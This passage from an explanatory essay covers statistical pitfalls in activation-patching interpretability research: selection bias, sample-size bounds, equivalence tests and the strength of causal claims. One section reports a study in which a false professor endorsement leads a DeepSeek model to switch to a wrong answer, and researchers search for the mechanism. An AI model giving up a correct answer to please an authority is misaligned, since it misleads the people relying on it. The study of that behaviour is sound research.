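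In the earlier example of 32 equal layers, each with a true recovery of 0.10, the best layer in the sweep scored 0.27 on average. A second run of that layer on new prompts would average 0.10, but pooling it with the sweep would give 0.18. Pooling the sweep with four new runs would still give 0.13. Leaving out the sweep gives an unbiased estimate, averaging 0.10, even with only one new run.

Run B alone gives a less precise estimate of recovery, 0.21 ± 0.22, compared with ±0.155 for both runs together. The wider interval is appropriate if the researcher used Run A to choose the layer. If the layer came from another paper or a separate set of prompts, the researcher can pool both runs.

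Tai's audit allows a 5 per cent chance of error when selecting a layer and 15 per cent when comparing sources, which limits the chance of a wrong label to 20 per cent. The 15 per cent limit, and therefore the overall guarantee, also depends on using different problems for the selection and the comparison.

### How many problems a verdict needs

Tai also gives a number of problems that is enough to decide whether a clean state's advantage over a control exceeds a chosen threshold:

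*n* = 2 ln(2/α) / Δ²

Here Δ is the distance between the true advantage and the threshold, and α is the accepted chance of error. Each problem counts as 1 if only the clean state restored the answer, −1 if only the control did, and 0 if both or neither did. By Hoeffding's inequality, the chance that the average over *n* problems differs from the true advantage by more than Δ is at most 2e^(−*n*Δ²/2). Setting this bound equal to α and solving for *n* gives the formula.

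Tai's threshold was 25 percentage points, with α = 0.15. In the Llama puzzle condition, the clean state led random vectors by 2.7 points, about 22 points short of the threshold. At that distance, the formula gives 5.18/0.22², or about 107 problems, slightly more than the 100 Tai used. In the Llama few-shot condition, the lead was 18 points, only 7 short of the threshold, so the number of problems needed rises to about 1,060.

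These numbers are sufficient but not necessary, because Hoeffding's inequality allows for the largest possible variance. In the few-shot condition, the 95% interval from 100 problems extended 10 points either side of the estimate. With the same spread and a true lead of 18 points, about 420 problems would give an 80% chance of an interval that excludes a lead of 25 points. Hoeffding's inequality also requires outcomes with a fixed range, so it doesn't apply directly to recoveries based on logit differences, which can be far above 1 or below 0.

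As with prompts, testing more problems is no substitute for using more seeds. Tai used one seed in the few-shot condition, so testing 1,060 problems would give a precise estimate of the lead over that seed's vectors, but the lead over another seed's vectors could differ. In the Llama puzzle condition, random vectors from three seeds restored between 40 and 45 per cent of the same 100 answers. A shift of 7 points would bring the few-shot lead up to the threshold.

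### Showing that an effect is too small to matter

A non-significant margin in Run B doesn't show that the target layer has no advantage over the controls, because a small or noisy experiment will usually give a non-significant margin even if the advantage is real. *Replication of null results* (Pawel, Heyard and colleagues, 2024) criticises large replication projects that counted two non-significant results as a successful replication. Researchers can nearly always meet that criterion by making their samples small enough.

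Equivalence testing is a better method. Lakens (2017), in *Equivalence Tests*, explains a version with two one-sided tests:

1. Choose the smallest effect that would matter, such as a margin of 0.10.
2. Test whether the data reject a true margin of 0.10 or more.
3. Test whether they also reject a true margin of −0.10 or less.

If both tests reject at the 5% level, the researcher can say that any difference is too small to matter. This is the same as checking that the 90% interval lies entirely between −0.10 and 0.10. The tests can't show that the difference is exactly zero, but few researchers need them to.

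Run B's margin over the control mean was 0.07. If the margin also has a standard error of 0.112, its 90% interval runs from −0.11 to 0.25, so Run B does not show equivalence. Even if the true margin were zero, the researcher would need 11 such runs for an 80% chance of showing equivalence. The number needed may be lower, because a target and controls tested on the same prompts share some error, which cancels in the margin.

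Researchers have to set equivalence bounds before seeing the data, because almost any result is "equivalent" within wide enough bounds. In Tai's Llama puzzle condition, the interval for the clean state's lead over random vectors fits within bounds of 15 points but not 10. In the Qwen few-shot condition, which has only 22 problems, the interval runs from −18 to 27 points and does not fit even within bounds of 25. Tai found no clear separation between the sources in that condition, and notes that this is not an equivalence test.

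### Seven patching tests that found no mechanism

A null result is harder to interpret when researchers didn't know where to find the mechanism they were looking for. Li, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *Chain-of-Thought Oversight Requires Separate Evidence for Faithfulness and Monitorability*, studied how a false endorsement changes a model's answers. They gave a 14-billion-parameter DeepSeek model multiple-choice questions with and without a sentence saying that a Stanford professor believed a particular wrong answer. On 48 questions, the model was right without the endorsement and switched to the professor's answer with it.

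To find where this happened, Li and colleagues copied states from the run without the endorsement into the run with it and measured how much of the original preference for the right answer returned. They then subtracted the average recovery on control questions, where the endorsement hadn't changed the answer. The difference should be positive if the mechanism is specific to the switch.

They ran seven tests of this kind. One scanned the last 24 token positions at each of six layers, on 33 changed questions and 33 controls, and found sites with a positive difference. Patching those sites together gave a negative difference, and so did a test on held-out questions. None of the other tests was positive either. The scan's result looks like a selection effect, since the best of 144 combinations of layer and position will usually look good by chance.

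The seven tests don't rule out a mechanism, because the endorsement changes the model's answers and can only do so through the model's internal states. The tests may have missed the mechanism for several reasons.

One is how Li and colleagues measured recovery. They divided the patch's effect on the logit difference by the gap between the two runs, then limited every score to between 0 and 1. On control questions, the endorsement didn't change the answer, so the gap may be small. If a patch moves the logit difference by 2 on a changed question with a gap of 6, and by 0.4 on a control with a gap of 0.5, the scores are 0.33 and 0.80. Subtracting the control score from the changed-question score then gives a negative number, even though the patch had five times the effect on the changed question.

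Limiting the scores to between 0 and 1 adds another distortion. If noise gives two controls raw scores of 2 and −2, the raw scores average 0, but the limited scores of 1 and 0 average 0.5. Li and colleagues recognise both problems and caution that a negative difference isn't direct evidence of a weaker mechanism on the changed questions.

The search also skipped most layers and covered only the last 24 positions, while the professor's endorsement comes well before them, ahead of the question. The influence may also pass through many components, so that no small set restores the answer. Li and colleagues describe the behaviour as "not compactly localized under the tested methods", and the evidence supports no stronger conclusion. The held-out test does count against the specific claim that the sites from the scan restore changed answers more than unchanged ones on this measure.

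### What an intervention can support

*Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise* (Joshi, Mueller and colleagues, 2026) sorts claims about models by the evidence they need, following the computer scientist Judea Pearl. Observations can show that a layer's state correlates with the answer. Interventions can show that changing the state changes the output, on average over the prompts tested. A counterfactual claim is that the model would have answered a particular prompt differently without the layer's contribution.

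Joshi and colleagues argue that a successful patching intervention shows that a component is sufficient to shift the output, but not that it is necessary or that no other component could have the same effect. Running more seeds does not resolve either question.

In a pilot study of 186 claims from 50 papers, Joshi and colleagues judged that readers could take roughly half as stronger than the evidence. A typical case is a patching result described as finding "the circuit". The figure depends on how the annotators interpreted verbs such as "encodes", which many researchers use loosely. Joshi and colleagues blame unsettled terminology more than unreliable findings.

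Joshi and colleagues' treatment of counterfactuals is open to the objection that a researcher can run a language model on one prompt with and without a component and observe both outputs, while nobody can both treat and not treat the same patient at the same moment. The researcher must still decide what to put in the component's place and what to hold fixed, and the results for attention heads in GPT-2 small showed how much those choices matter. Joshi and colleagues themselves say it is an open question when patching amounts to a true counterfactual.

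Lin and Liu (2026), in *Mechanistic Interpretability Must Disclose Identification Assumptions for Causal Claims*, want authors to write such choices down. They name three assumptions behind claims from activation patching:

- The patched components account for all the causal routes to the behaviour.
- The patch doesn't activate a dormant route.
- The measured output reflects the behaviour of interest.

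Replication does not test the assumptions behind a causal claim. In Liu and Chen's experiments with planted pathways, patches succeeded through the wrong route on every seed. Lin and Liu ask authors to say in the abstract whether a claim is causal and to name the strategy that supports it. Authors should then list the strategy's assumptions, test at least one or say what would count against it, and explain how the conclusions would change if that assumption failed.

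Lin and Liu's evidence that researchers neglect this is mixed. None of the 30 papers in their larger audit had a dedicated section on such assumptions, but the coders worked from titles, abstracts and basic details, so they were very unlikely to find one. A smaller audit covered the main text of ten papers. None had such a section either, though six partly discussed their assumptions. One person coded those ten papers, which Lin and Liu had not chosen at random.

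The recommendation doesn't depend on those counts, and it would make failed replications easier to interpret. If Run A had predicted the effect on any prompt about landmarks, a failure on new landmark prompts would clearly count against that prediction.

### Five claims of increasing strength

Researchers can make at least five claims based on a patching experiment. The last column shows how each applies to the invented runs, assuming Run B used new prompts.

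| Claim | What supports it | What a failed second run does to it | Runs A and B |
|---|---|---|---|
| This patch had this effect in this run | A rerun on the same draws | Nothing | Holds: 0.42 in Run A, 0.21 in Run B |
| The direction repeats | The same sign in several runs | A clear reversal counts strongly against it, but a smaller effect doesn't | Tentatively supported |
| The size repeats | New runs within a tolerance set in advance | The new estimate replaces the old one if Run A chose the layer | Unsupported |
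| This layer matters more than every tested alternative | A lead over the strongest control on new draws | The researcher withdraws it until a direct comparison | Unsupported |
| This layer carries out the proposed computation | Experiments in which rival mechanisms predict different results | It counts against the claim only if the claim predicted an effect there | Untested |

A matching sign in a second run is weak evidence that the effect's direction replicates. If the true effect were zero, one further run would match the original sign 50 per cent of the time, while five further runs would all match it only about 3 per cent of the time. The size of Run B's effect adds some support, since a one-sided test gives p = 0.03. That test is fair because the researcher predicted a positive effect. But the controls in Run B also recovered 0.14 on average, so much of the positive effect may come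 from patching in general rather than from patching this layer.

Whether the effect size counts as replicated depends on the tolerance chosen. Run B fails Kim's 1.5-times rule, but a fall of 1.3 standard errors doesn't show that the underlying effect changed. If the researcher suspects that a new sentence template halves the effect from 0.42 to 0.21, they would need five runs with each template for an 80 per cent chance of detecting the difference, given a standard error of 0.112 per run.

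The claim that the layer beats every alternative can hold even if its effect shrinks. In Run B, the target layer scored 0.21 and the strongest control scored 0.24. If the control had dropped to 0.05, the target would still have had a clear lead. The 0.03 difference is far too small to show that the control is better, but Run B doesn't support the claim, which requires the target to lead. The obvious next experiment is to patch both layers on the same new prompts, with enough prompts and seeds to estimate the difference.

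Even if the two runs had matched exactly, they would not have tested whether the layer carries out a computation. A precise null result on new landmark prompts would refute the claim that layer 12 computes the country of any landmark, but a null result in a retrained model would not. To support the claim, the researcher needs a test that distinguishes it from competing explanations, such as randomising the layer's weights or changing two components together.

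Kadu and colleagues offer a good model for reporting mixed outcomes like these. They label each main claim separately. "Proved" means they have a theorem, and "exact" means the claim follows directly from which states the experiment produced. "Post hoc" marks a new analysis of data they had already inspected, while "exploratory" marks an analysis they chose after seeing the data. A "replicated" claim met a criterion registered before the new data. A "floor-limited" comparison had control effects too small to measure above rounding noise, and a "failed" claim was a planned hypothesis that missed its criterion.

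Kadu and colleagues report that two of their hypotheses failed. One predicted that a circuit identified with one kind of patching would work less well under another kind, in both directions. They state that none of their other results relies on these hypotheses.

With these labels, the choice of layer in Run A would be exploratory. If the researcher had registered a one-sided test of direction before Run B, the direction would count as replicated. If they had also registered tests of whether the effect's size fell within Kim's tolerance and whether it exceeded the strongest control, Run B would have failed both.
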